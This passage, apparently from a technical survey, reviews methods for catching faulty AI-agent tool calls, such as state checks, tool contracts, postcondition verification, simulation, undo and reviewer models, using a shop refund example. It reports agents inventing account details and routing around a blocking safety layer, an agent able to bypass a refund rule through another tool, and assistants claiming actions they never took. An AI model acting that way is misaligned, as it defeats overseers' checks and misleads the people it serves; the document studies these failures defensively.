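None of the rows covers a mistaken operation, such as a write taken for a read. The study was unlikely to find many of these because it looked for faulty calls only among those that had produced an error, and an agent that successfully deletes the wrong file produces none. The 7.9% therefore includes only failures that produced an error, and the number of silent failures is unknown.

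Recovering from a clean failure still takes time. Agents that recovered from a faulty command typically needed three more steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30.3% of the cases that the researchers traced, the agent never retried the command.

### How well StateMirror works

For the main test, human experts labeled 2,508 actions by four coding agents and found 1,401 of them faulty. StateMirror had a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 72.2%. Its F1 score, which combines the two into a number between 0 and 1, was 0.817. The table compares StateMirror with three language models acting as judges, and with a version of StateMirror that flags every assumption without testing it.

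| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Median time per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94.0% | 72.2% | 0.817 | 1.5 milliseconds |
| Flag every assumption | 57.9% | 97.9% | 0.728 | 0.75 milliseconds |
| Qwen3.7 Plus as judge | 69.4% | 53.5% | 0.604 | 17.7 seconds |
| Codex 5.6 Sol as judge | 64.0% | 54.2% | 0.587 | 14.5 seconds |
| Kimi K3 as judge | 77.1% | 44.5% | 0.565 | 16.8 seconds |

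More than half of the actions were faulty, so a program that flagged every action would have had an F1 score of 0.717, higher than any of the judges. The judges also got a condensed account of the project, while StateMirror could look up any file. The comparison is good evidence that reading the actual state helps, but weaker evidence about how well a model could judge a call if it had the same access.

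Most of StateMirror's misses came from the extraction step, which left out an assumption, such as one implicit in a command's options, so StateMirror never tested it. Many of the false alarms were about files that didn't exist yet but that the action, or an earlier one, would create.

StateMirror raised few false alarms in live use. It checked 3,829 actions as SWE-agent worked on 385 tasks. It issued 50 warnings, and in 46 of those cases the action failed immediately afterwards.

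The researchers then tested whether blocking faulty calls helps. They replayed 79 runs up to the point where StateMirror had found a fault, then let the agent continue with blocking turned on. With blocking, the agents took 15.8% less time and used 11.8% fewer tokens than in the original runs, but they solved the same number of tasks, 48 of 79.

The agents probably saved time without solving more tasks because StateMirror gave them information sooner that they would have received anyway. Without it, a command that refers to a missing file would have failed, and the agent would have seen the error. The savings apply only to the runs with a detected fault, 79 from a set of 475.

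Checking the call against the current state would probably not have saved the PocketOS database. The volume the agent deleted existed and the token was valid, so a program could not have detected a false assumption from the command. Stopping the deletion would have required a rule about which environment the agent could change.

### Checking shell commands

Althoubi tested simpler checks on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid commands from a collection that people had written and reviewed. The rest were altered copies, with equal numbers of four kinds of error: a program that doesn't exist, broken syntax, an invalid long option such as `--colr`, and an invalid short option such as `-q`. Three checks ran on each command:

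- The shell's own parser checked the syntax without running the command.
- A lookup checked that the program was installed.
- A third check compared the options with those in the program's help text and manual.

Together, the checks caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The first two checks alone caught half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from the third check, which flagged options that the program accepted but the checker had failed to find in the help text.

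The "half" reflects how Althoubi built the test. Two of its four equal groups were nonexistent programs and broken syntax, which are exactly what the first two checks catch. If real agents mostly get options wrong, these checks will catch a much smaller share of their errors. False alarms should still be rare, though the lookup can cause some by missing shortcuts that a user has defined.

Althoubi also tried ignoring the most ambiguous kind of option, a single dash followed by several letters. This reduced the false-positive rate to 7.0%. Recall could not have fallen, because none of the invalid commands had an error in an option of that kind.

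He proposes blocking a command only when the syntax or the program is wrong, and warning the agent when an option looks wrong. The agent can still use an unusual option that the help text doesn't list.

### How many of the alarms would be false?

In Althoubi's test, the check had 95.8% recall and a 10.0% false-positive rate. That false-positive rate was tolerable because four-fifths of the commands were invalid, so 97.5% of the alarms were correct. Agents in ordinary use make far more correct calls than faulty ones, so at the same rates a smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

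If a share π of calls is faulty, and a check has recall r and false-positive rate f, then the share of its alarms that are correct is:

rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

If 1% of 1,000 calls were faulty, the full check would catch about 10 faulty calls and wrongly flag 99 of the 990 correct ones. The table shows the same calculation for a fault rate of 8%, which is close to the rate in Shan and colleagues' study, and for the less strict versions of the check.

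| Check | Share of calls that are faulty | True alarms per 1,000 calls | False alarms per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 1% | 10 | 99 |
| All three checks | 8% | 77 | 92 |
| Ignoring ambiguous options | 1% | 10 | 69 |
| Ignoring ambiguous options | 8% | 77 | 64 |
| Syntax and program only | 1% | 5 | 0 |
| Syntax and program only | 8% | 40 | 0 |

This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the rates for artificial errors also hold for real ones and takes the 8% from a study of different faults. Althoubi tested only 42 commands from a real model, all valid, which is too few to estimate either rate.

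Even so, the calculation shows why a check that runs on every call needs a very low false-positive rate. At a 1% fault rate, about ten of every eleven alarms from the full check would be false. If each alarm blocked the call, the false ones would waste a step and might lead the agent to replace a good command with a worse one. StateMirror's live results were much better, with four unconfirmed warnings in 3,829 actions, partly because it lets doubtful cases through.

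### File edits that can be checked and edits that can't

Missing files and invalid options usually cause errors even without a check. A check prevents more harm when the mistaken call would otherwise succeed, such as when an agent edits a file by line number after the lines have moved.

Althoubi compared several ways of specifying where an edit goes, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. Before applying an edit, he changed the file, for example by adding a line above the target or altering the indentation.

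| How the edit specifies its place | Correct after a disturbance | Silent failures after a disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |
| Quoting the old code, which must match exactly | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quoting the old code, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoting the old code, accepting a close match | 97.7% | 2.3% |

When lines had shifted by just one, edits that located code by line number corrupted nearly every file. An instruction such as "replace lines 40 to 52" doesn't include the code it is meant to replace, so the software can't tell that the lines have moved. If an edit quotes that code, the software can search the file for it and refuse the edit if it isn't there.

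Exact matching rejected most of the disturbed edits, including many that a person could have placed easily. Close matching placed nearly all of them, but its silent failure rate rose from 2.3% to 39.3% when an edit changed two parts of a file. When an edit named the function to replace, it hit a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even in an undisturbed file.

Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, accepts a close match only if it is very similar to the quoted code and clearly better than the next candidate. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it applied only about half of the disturbed single edits, compared with 98% for ordinary close matching. The extra refusals are often worth it because an agent can usually recover from one by reading the file again.

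The shop could do the same by making `cancel_order` require the customer's email address as well as the order number, and refuse the call if the email address doesn't match the order. An agent that had mixed up two customers' order numbers would then get an error it could correct. The check would miss the mistake if the agent had mixed up the customers themselves, because it would supply the wrong customer's email address along with that customer's order number.

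### ToolGate's contracts

The checks so far apply to any command or file, but others depend on what a particular tool is for. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool t a contract, written {P} t {Q}, where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition.

ToolGate keeps a "trusted state", a list of facts with their values and types. At first it contains only what the user has said. When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate finds suitable candidates and removes those whose preconditions the trusted state doesn't meet. It runs one of the remaining tools and checks the result against that tool's postcondition. A result that passes goes into the trusted state, where later preconditions can refer to it. ToolGate discards any other result and tries the next candidate.

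On real MCP servers for navigation, code repositories and financial analysis, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran, most often because the agent had invented a value. It rejected the results of another 11.8%, most often because they were empty. The table shows the average success rate across the three kinds of task with parts of the contracts removed.

| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
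|---|---|---|
| Full contracts | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| Without preconditions | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| Without postconditions | 46.2% | 30.9% |
| Without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |

Postconditions contributed more than preconditions with both models. An empty result raises no error, so an agent without postconditions may continue as if the search had worked. But the table measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, and the paper doesn't report how many rejected calls and results were good.

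At least one rejection in the paper's examples looks unnecessary. A user asks what the weather is like in New York, and a tool returns a report of sunny and 72 degrees. ToolGate discards the report because the contract also requires the humidity, then calls a second weather service.

A postcondition is checked only after the tool has run, and discarding the result doesn't undo the tool's effects. Trying another tool after a failed check is therefore harmless for a weather lookup but can duplicate a payment. Suppose `refund_payment` sends $25 and returns a confirmation that lacks a field its contract requires. ToolGate would leave its trusted state unchanged, with no record of the refund, and move on to the next suitable tool. If that were `transfer_funds`, the customer could get the money twice. When a tool that changes something fails its postcondition, the software should find out what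 happened before it tries anything else.

### When a call may have partly worked

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a check for this situation. A call is "atomic" if its response reliably shows whether it took effect. Many real calls are not atomic because they can time out after taking effect, complete only some of their changes, or make changes that take time to appear in the records.

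After an unclear response, their software reads the records and asks whether the postcondition holds. There are three possible answers:

- **True:** the call worked, so the software reports success and doesn't repeat it.
- **False:** the call didn't work, so the software tries again.
- **Unknown:** the records don't settle the matter, so the software waits and checks again.

The third answer is needed because a refund may have been issued but not yet appear in the records. Each retry also carries the same idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognize and ignore a repeated request, if the server supports such keys.

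This check can prevent a mistaken second call, because whether that call runs depends on the check's result, but it can't prevent the first call from going wrong. At the shop, a refund that times out would no longer automatically lead to another refund.

The researchers tested the method in a simulator with two tasks, activating a customer's account and recording an invoice. They ran an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite 25 times in each condition. At the highest fault level, 35% of calls timed out after the request had gone out.

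| Task and fault level | Runs with duplicate effects, retrying without a check | Runs with duplicate effects, checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Activate customer, low | 20% | 0% |
| Activate customer, medium | 44% | 16% |
| Activate customer, high | 72% | 20% |
| Record invoice, low | 32% | 0% |
| Record invoice, medium | 52% | 16% |
| Record invoice, high | 76% | 20% |

At the highest fault level, the agent that retried without a check still completed 96% of the invoice tasks, even though 76% of its runs had duplicate effects. A benchmark that measured only task success would not have detected the duplicate effects.

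The improvement over an ordinary agent may be smaller than the table suggests, because the first agent was instructed to retry without checking. With 25 runs per condition, the differences for activating a customer at the low and medium levels also fall just short of statistical significance.

In a separate comparison, an agent that checked but never retried completed about 80% of the tasks and produced duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 72% and 28% for an agent that checked and then retried. The gap is too small to show that retries are harmful, but it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the check. Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that the check can read out-of-date records, which may explain some of the remaining duplicates.

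### A rule for the shop's refunds

The shop needs a precondition for `refund_payment` that uses its payment records:

amount requested ≤ amount paid − amount already refunded

In the run that ended with a $2,525 refund, the customer had paid $25 and `cancel_order` had already returned all of it, which left $0 for `refund_payment` to send. The table applies the rule to that run and four variations.

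| Situation | Paid | Already refunded | Requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original run | $25 | $25 | $2,500 | Refused |
| The agent converts the cents but repeats the refund | $25 | $25 | $25 | Refused |
| The agent doesn't cancel the order first, and reads cents as dollars | $25 | $0 | $2,500 | Refused |
| The shop owes $10 for a damaged item | $25 | $0 | $10 | Allowed |
| The agent picks another customer's order | $25 | $0 | $25 | Allowed |

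The rule stops both of the original mistakes even though the description of `cancel_order` is still incomplete, because it depends on the recorded refund rather than on what the agent or the developer believed the tool would do. It also allows the partial refund that some of the stricter types would have blocked. It can't detect the last mistake, because that refund is consistent with the records and conflicts only with what the customer asked for.

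The rule needs accurate records and consistent units. If `cancel_order` sends its refund without recording it on the order, the rule will still stop the $2,500 payment but will allow a second $25 refund. If the shop stores the price as 2500 cents and the rule compares that number with a request for 2500 dollars without converting it, the rule repeats the mistake it was meant to catch and allows the refund.

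The check can also fail because of timing. If two agents handle the same complaint, both may read the records before either refund is recorded, and both refunds will pass. The rule is therefore safest inside the payment system, which can check the balance and reserve the money in one step. A check in the software around the agent leaves a gap between reading the records and making the payment.

### Who writes the rules?

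StateMirror doesn't require anyone to write rules for each project, because it derives a command's assumptions from the command itself. This works for general facts, such as whether a file exists. It wouldn't produce the refund rule, because a call to `refund_payment` doesn't include the requirement that a refund not exceed the balance. Mansoor and colleagues wrote their postconditions by hand for this reason, and they describe the work required for each new task as a limitation. ToolGate bases its contracts on the tools' official documentation, so any errors there could end up in the contracts.

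A model could translate a shop's written policy into formal rules, but errors in the translation may be hard to see because a rule can pass every check of its form and still have the wrong meaning. Dantas and colleagues report a test in which GPT-4o turned descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. The output was valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. GPT-4o is an old model and planning problems aren't refund policies, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a current model would get the shop's rule wrong.

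An incomplete rule can be worse than it looks, because people may rely on it. Mansoor and colleagues give the example of a check that tests only whether an invoice exists, and so passes an invoice with no amount. In the shop, an agent can get around a rule on `refund_payment` by using `transfer_funds`, and the records will still show that the shop owes the refund.

In a study described in a survey by Dantas and colleagues, agents often made up account details and tried another route when a safety layer blocked their actions. The study used τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The layer blocked up to 94% of the actions that broke the rules, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. The finding comes from only this study, which tested two fairly small models, and Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest rating for certainty.

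StateMirror's refusals led to much better results. In a test with 100 faulty calls, agents replaced 95 with calls that no longer had the fault. The difference may depend on what the agent can usefully do after a refusal. An agent that has requested a missing file can look for the right one, but an agent that has requested a refund the customer has already received should stop. ToolGate's instructions tell the model to "be persistent and creative in finding alternative solutions", which is suitable when a file is missing but dangerous when a refund has already been paid.

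The shop can reduce this risk by explaining why in the refusal. After reading "Amount exceeds balance", the agent may try a smaller amount or a different tool. "This order was refunded in full when it was cancelled; no further payment is due" corrects the false belief behind the call and gives the agent something true to tell the customer.

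## Can an agent simulate a call before making it?

The shop's refund rule works only because somebody anticipated the mistake. Simulating a call can also reveal mistakes that nobody anticipated, because it shows what the call would do before it runs. But the agent, or the software around it, still has to notice that the simulated result is wrong.

Four kinds of simulation differ in what produces the predicted effect.

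| Method | What produces the prediction | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The tool itself, in a mode meant to change nothing | The mode may leave out part of what a real call does |
| Copy of the environment | The tool's real code, running on copied data | The copy may be incomplete or out of date |
| Emulated tool | A language model that imitates the tool | The model may not know about an effect, or may invent one |
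| Forecast | The agent's own model, predicting what will happen next | The false belief behind the call may also shape the forecast |

### Dry runs

One common dry run is an infrastructure plan. A tool that manages servers compares the setup a developer wants with the existing one, lists what it would create, change or delete, and makes the changes only after someone approves the list. Another common dry run is a database transaction that ends in a rollback. The database runs the command, reports the result, such as the number of deleted rows, and then restores the data.

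The code that produces a plan can predict the wrong changes. Suppose the shop's developer gave `cancel_order` a dry-run mode, later added the automatic refund and forgot to update the mode. The preview would omit the refund, as the tool's description does.

An agent can test a command by running it inside a database transaction and then rolling the transaction back, but the rollback restores only the database. If `cancel_order` contacts an outside payment company during the transaction, the test sends real money, and the rollback erases the shop's record of the payment.

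*Sandlock* (2026) describes a similar approach for files. Its software redirects a program's writes to a separate layer and combines that layer with the original files whenever the program reads. Afterwards, the software can commit the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. The program doesn't need its own dry-run mode, but the software captures only file changes.

### Copies and their limits

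A rehearsal in a copy has four steps:

1. The software copies the data and programs that the call could affect.
2. It runs the call in the copy.
3. It compares the copy before and after the call.
4. If the changes are acceptable, it applies them to the original or makes the call there. Otherwise it deletes the copy.

*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang, 2026) describes a file system that duplicates data only when a program changes it. In preliminary tests, creating a copy of the files took less than 350 microseconds, regardless of their size.

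Making sure that the copy includes everything is harder. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of a Python program that works with a database. If the software copies only the database, the program may rely on outdated information about it. If the software copies only the program, trial changes leak into other copies through the shared database.

A copy also goes out of date. A refund may look correct in a copy made at noon, but staff may have already refunded the customer by the time the agent makes the call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) examines three checks that can run just before a change takes effect. The strictest blocks the change if anything in the system has changed. Another blocks it only if the record the agent read has changed, and the third tests whether the change is still safe. In a busy shop, the strictest check would block nearly every refund, because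 some other customer is always placing an order. The third check avoids this, but it needs a rule for what counts as safe, such as the one that compares a refund with the remaining balance.

The shop can't copy some things, such as the payment company's systems and the customer's inbox. It could connect its copy to a test account at the payment company, but the test account may behave differently from the live one. Rehearsing an email can show the recipient and the text, but not what the recipient will do in response.

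### From ToolEmu to trained imitators

When a tool isn't safe to run, a language model can imitate it. ToolEmu (2023) started this line of work to test agents for risky behavior. The emulator reads a tool's description and writes a reply to each call, so researchers don't have to build or run the tool.

*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) points out that ToolEmu's validation checked only whether the emulated replies were plausible and never compared them with a real service's. Plausible replies are enough to find out whether an agent would behave badly in a believable situation, but not to predict what a particular call will do.

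Some later systems still work this way. *SynthTools* (2025) emulates tools from their specifications, and checks the replies by hand and with a model acting as judge. Others use real replies:

- *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) presents a model that imitates more than 7,000 web services, and measures how closely its wording matches theirs.
- *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has an evaluator compare a model's simulated replies with real ones, including whether they fit the earlier calls.
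- *MCP-Persona* (2026) simulates tools with ordinary code. Its researchers took 50 real interactions with the workplace app Lark, half of them failures, and repeated them in the simulator from the same starting state.
- *Firefly* (2026) looks up recorded replies, and 78.9% of the replies that reach the agent are exact copies of real ones. If a call differs in meaning from every recorded call, the simulator returns an error instead of guessing.

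Most of these systems provide environments for training or testing agents. Previewing a live call is harder because the simulator also needs the current data.

### What an emulator misses in the shop

Suppose the shop's agent rehearses its three calls for the $25 order, first with an emulator given only the tool descriptions and then in a faithful copy with simulated payments. The customer should receive $25.

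| Amount the agent sends to `refund_payment` | Total paid, according to the emulator | Total paid in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 2500 | $2,500 | $2,525 |
| 25 | $25 | $50 |

In the first row, the emulator's preview omits the automatic refund but still looks wrong because $2,500 is far too much. In the second row, the agent has converted the cents correctly and the preview shows the $25 it expects, so the mistaken call looks safe. The copy shows the extra $25 because it runs the code of `cancel_order`.

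In Zhang's experiment, a language model imitated web services much more accurately when it had their source code. In MIRAGE, the model stands in for a web service during software tests. Zhang ran 110 test scenarios on real services from three small applications and on their imitations, then compared the replies, allowing for values that naturally vary, such as timestamps. On average, the model gave correct replies in 93% of scenarios when it had the service's source code, and in 18% when it had only the code of the program calling the service and a summary of past traffic.

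One of the services declines payments above $100. When a test charged $100.01, a program that replayed recorded traffic approved the payment, because the recordings contained no refusals. The model could find the limit in the source code.

Zhang tried two more capable models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, on 90 scenarios that the original model had failed without the source code. Together they fixed only 11, so the main obstacle was missing information. The experiment didn't test a model that had only a description, so the 18% isn't an estimate for emulators like ToolEmu.

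### Can models predict what a call changes?

A simulator can predict a tool's reply correctly and still be wrong about its effects. For example, `cancel_order` could reply "Order cancelled" whether or not it also sent a refund. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) therefore scored predictions of the reply separately from predictions of the changed data.

The researchers took 400 calls from 167 simulated environments. For each call, they gave a model the data as it stood before the call, the arguments and the tool's code, and asked it to predict the reply and every change to the data. They ran the code to get the right answers. The table gives the range across seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

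| Changes the call makes | Predictions with all the data correct |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

Across all calls that changed something, the models scored between 10% and 23%. The largest updates were sometimes easier because they repeated one simple change, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar.

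Models tended to miss secondary effects. For example, one call for returning equipment updates four values and creates a log entry, but five of the seven models left out the log entry. When a call made at least three changes, four of the models got the reply right but the data wrong in 50% to 64% of their failures, so the error could not be detected from the reply.

A prediction fails if any value is wrong, even a timestamp or identifier that the tool generates as it runs. GPT-5.4 predicted the log entry but failed because it guessed the wrong identifier for it. Such values were involved in only 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. The models also ran with reasoning off, and might do better with it on.

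These scores are much lower than MIRAGE's 93%, mainly because Zhang checked what the service replied and tolerated harmless differences, while Liu and colleagues checked all the data behind the reply. An agent previewing a refund needs that data. If the code and data are both available, running the code on a copy of the data is more reliable than asking a model to predict the result.

An agent that forecasts its own actions usually has neither. *World of Workflows* shows the difficulty in business software where 55 automatic workflows run out of the agent's sight. In one example, giving an employee more than three assets lowers the employee's security clearance. That triggers another workflow, which takes away assets that require a higher clearance than the employee now has. The agent sees only messages that its assignments succeeded. When the researchers gave agents a log of every change,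 task success rose by up to seven times. The agents got this log after each call, so it wasn't a preview, but the improvement shows how much the missing information mattered.

Training an agent to predict the results of its actions may not make it act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to make these predictions in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They trained one version on the true results and another on results taken from different actions.

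| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% |
| True results | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mismatched results | 27.3% | 34.6% |

The agent trained on mismatched results became worse at prediction but gained almost as much in task success, so most of the gain did not come from learning what actions do. Che and colleagues found that the trained agents considered more alternatives and repeated themselves less.

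### Do previews prevent wrong actions?

An accurate preview helps only if it changes what the agent does. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, compared agents with no previews, agents that could ask for one, and agents whose actions had to pass one. In each preview, a language model predicted the consequences of an action. In the strictest version, the software sent an action back for revision if its predicted consequences broke a safety rule. The first number in each cell is the score for following safety rules in office-style tasks, and the second is the score for completing the tasks, both out of 100.

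| Model | No preview | Optional preview | Blocking preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |

Optional previews made two models safer and two less safe. Agents that asked for a preview changed their action afterwards in 88% to 95% of cases, but by the researchers' measure this improved safety at most 20% of the time.

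Blocking improved safety for all four models, though it used 6.3 times as many tokens. In a second test, with simulated household tasks, confirmed safe completions rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell for the other three models. Safety gains could persist even when Zhao and colleagues corrupted the predictions, so some of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, whatever the preview contains.

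Better predictions alone may not prevent mistaken calls. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, let nine models rehearse their moves in an exact copy of a game or robot simulation. Average success changed by between −8 and +2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick rehearsed in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Requiring agents to rehearse made the results worse still. Agents often got stuck in loops or kept replanning without progress. These tasks require finding a good sequence of moves, though. A preview may be easier to use for judging a single call, such as a refund.

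An experiment in *SEAM* (2026) is closer to that situation. The agent was asked whether to submit or stop when it reached the review page that a booking website shows before the final click. In two sets of runs, this cut harmful bookings from 91.8% to 86.4% and from 75.9% to 64.4%, while completion of harmless bookings fell by less than three points. Harmful bookings fell by 17 and 27 points when the review page contained the fact that made the booking harmful, but by about five points or less when that fact was in an email.

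This suggests that a preview should explicitly state the fact that matters most to the agent's decision. The shop's agent might go ahead after seeing a list of changed records but stop after reading "the customer will receive $50 for a $25 order." The software could also compare the two amounts and block the payment without relying on the agent to notice.

### Undo and delayed commitment

If nobody can preview a call reliably, developers can try to make its effects reversible or hold them back until someone has checked them.

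An undo often has to be prepared before the call. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a database and leaves nothing to rebuild it from. CoAgent therefore splits each tool into three parts. The first saves what an undo will need, such as the database's structure and contents, the second makes the change, and the third can reverse it.

Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed this way. CoAgent marks these tools as unrecoverable and delays their calls until the agents ahead in the queue have committed their work. *Cordon* (2026) treats a whole task as one transaction, with a checkpoint before any irreversible effect. In the shop, software of this kind could hold both refunds until the end of the task and detect that they total $2,525 for a $25 order. But the customer has to wait, and the agent can't use anything that only a completed payment would return,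 such as a confirmation number.

Some systems repair mistakes with a second action instead. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, which has a model write a compensating action for each step in advance and runs the compensating actions in reverse order if the task fails. That model can make the same mistake about a tool as the agent. If `cancel_order` also issues a refund and the model doesn't account for it, the compensating action will reopen the order but leave the customer with the refund.

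An action may also be only partly reversible, or reversible only for a limited time. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services state the terms of an undo, such as its deadline, with each reply. It notes that a cloud service might reverse an action but not the charge for it. Railway delays deleting volumes for 48 hours, so users have until then to undo a deletion.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 tools on 20 MCP servers by how reversible their actions are, taking each call's arguments into account. They then tested a guard based on these ratings on 2,158 recorded runs. In all 29 runs where they could trace an attack to a specific action, the guard required approval for that action. A simpler rule that only separated reads from writes did so in 18 of them. The guard added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. Because the 29 runs were all attacks, they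 don't show how many honest mistakes the guard would catch.

The ratings are less certain. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved 148 ratings, but only 75 matched the originals. In experiments with files and databases, Waghmare and Sufi also found that recovery depended on what the software had saved and what had changed since. If the shop restored yesterday's database to reverse a mistaken cancellation, it would lose today's orders.

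Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. Even a good undo works only if someone notices the mistake in time. The shop may not discover a double refund until it reconciles its accounts, and by then the customer may have spent the money.

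## When should a second model or a person review a call?

Suppose a customer writes that a jacket is too small and asks for the next size up, and the shop's agent refunds the jacket. The order exists, the amount is right, and nobody has refunded her before, so the call passes the type check and satisfies the refund rule. It is still wrong, because she asked for an exchange. Fixed checks compare a call with the tool's types or the shop's records, and neither contains the customer's purpose. A reviewer who reads the conversation can compare the call with what she asked for.

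*FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same case, in which an agent processes a return when the user meant an exchange. The agent may have misread the customer or the tool. The reviewer doesn't need to know which, because either way the operation doesn't match the request.

### ToolCritic's eight types of error

In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to check an assistant's replies for eight types of error, in conversations about tasks such as booking a bus.

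| Error type | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Tool prediction | Calls the wrong tool |
| Premature invocation | Calls a tool before the user has supplied the necessary details |
| Required arguments | Gets a required input wrong |
| Optional arguments | Omits an optional input, gets it wrong or adds one nobody asked for |
| Observation reasoning | Contradicts the tool's result |
| Non-invocation confirmation | Claims to have done something without calling a tool |
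| Non-invocation hesitation | Has all the details but doesn't make the call |
| Non-invocation hallucination | Invents information that it should have looked up |

Hamad and colleagues started with correct conversations involving 40 tools. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one error into each of 2,400 conversations, 300 for each of eight error types, and explain what was wrong. They then added 2,400 correct conversations and trained Llama 3.1 8B as a critic on three-quarters of the total. On held-out conversations, the critic caught about 90% of the inserted errors, and about 80% of its alarms were correct.

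ToolCritic reads every reply before the user sees it. If it finds an error, it sends an explanation to the assistant, which gets one chance to revise. The critic's transcript includes the result of the call, so the tool has already run by then. Reviewing after the call is harmless for a bus search, but the shop's refund would already have gone out. Hamad and colleagues didn't measure how well the critic works without seeing the result.

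They then tested it on real mistakes by three models from 2024. A conversation counted as a success only if the assistant made every necessary call and no unnecessary call that changed something.

| Assistant | No review | Assistant reviews itself | ToolCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2% | 16.6% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4% | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% |

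The Llama results are unreliable because their standard deviation over two runs was as large as the average. Much of Claude's gain depended on the critic's explanation. Success reached only 20.0% when the critic gave just a general description of the error type. Even with full feedback, Claude's rate of incorrect actions (an action is a call that changes something) fell only from 55.7% to 46.3%.

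Hamad and colleagues designed ToolCritic for the tools in its training data and don't claim that it works on others. That is a serious limitation for an agent that gets its tools from MCP servers, where new tools keep appearing.

### How FAMA chooses helpers from past failures

FAMA mostly tries to prevent mistakes by giving the agent better information before it acts. It chooses this help according to how the agent has failed:

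1. The agent attempts a set of tasks alone.
2. Four models read each failed run. Each looks for one kind of failure: breaking a policy, taking the wrong information from a tool's output, misinterpreting the request, or stopping early.
3. An orchestrator model reads their findings and decides the main cause.
4. Another model picks a small set of helpers to address it. The options include a memory of the user's recent requests, an extractor that finds the relevant policy rules, a planner and a verifier.
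5. The agent attempts the tasks again with those helpers.

Saeidi and colleagues tested four open models on customer-service tasks from τ-bench (airline and retail), τ-trait (telehealth and telecom) and ACEBench. The first number in each cell is the percentage of tasks solved with FAMA, and the second is the best result from the other methods they compared.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telehealth | Telecom | ACEBench |
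|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 / 33.2 | 34.6 / 31.3 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 39.0 / 38.0 | 20.0 / 10.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.8 / 36.4 | 37.9 / 32.6 | 42.0 / 44.0 | 43.0 / 38.0 | 23.3 / 20.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.8 / 30.4 | 40.5 / 38.0 | 45.0 / 43.0 | 37.8 / 40.0 | 30.0 / 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 29.2 / 28.0 | 44.2 / 43.5 | 42.0 / 43.0 | 52.0 / 51.1 | 50.0 / 36.7 |

FAMA did best in 15 of the 20 comparisons, usually by a few points. The paper's headline gain of up to 27% is the difference between FAMA's 50.0% on ACEBench and the 23.3% scored by the benchmark's basic agent. That test had only 30 tasks, and FAMA solved four more than the next-best method. The researchers also appear to have diagnosed failures and measured gains on the same tasks, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

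These results provide little evidence about review itself, because FAMA selected a verifier only on ACEBench, where the largest gain came from a planner alone. On the other benchmarks it used the memory and the policy extractor, which remind the agent what the user wants and what the rules are.

### Reviewing a call before it runs

*Reinforced Agent* (Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh, 2026) places a reviewer between the agent and its tools. The reviewer approves each proposed call or sends it back with feedback, for up to five rounds. On τ²-bench, this raised GPT-4o's average success rate from 48.7% to 55.8%. The whole gain came from telecom tasks, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. On retail tasks, which are the closest to the shop, success went from 62.9% to 62.6%.

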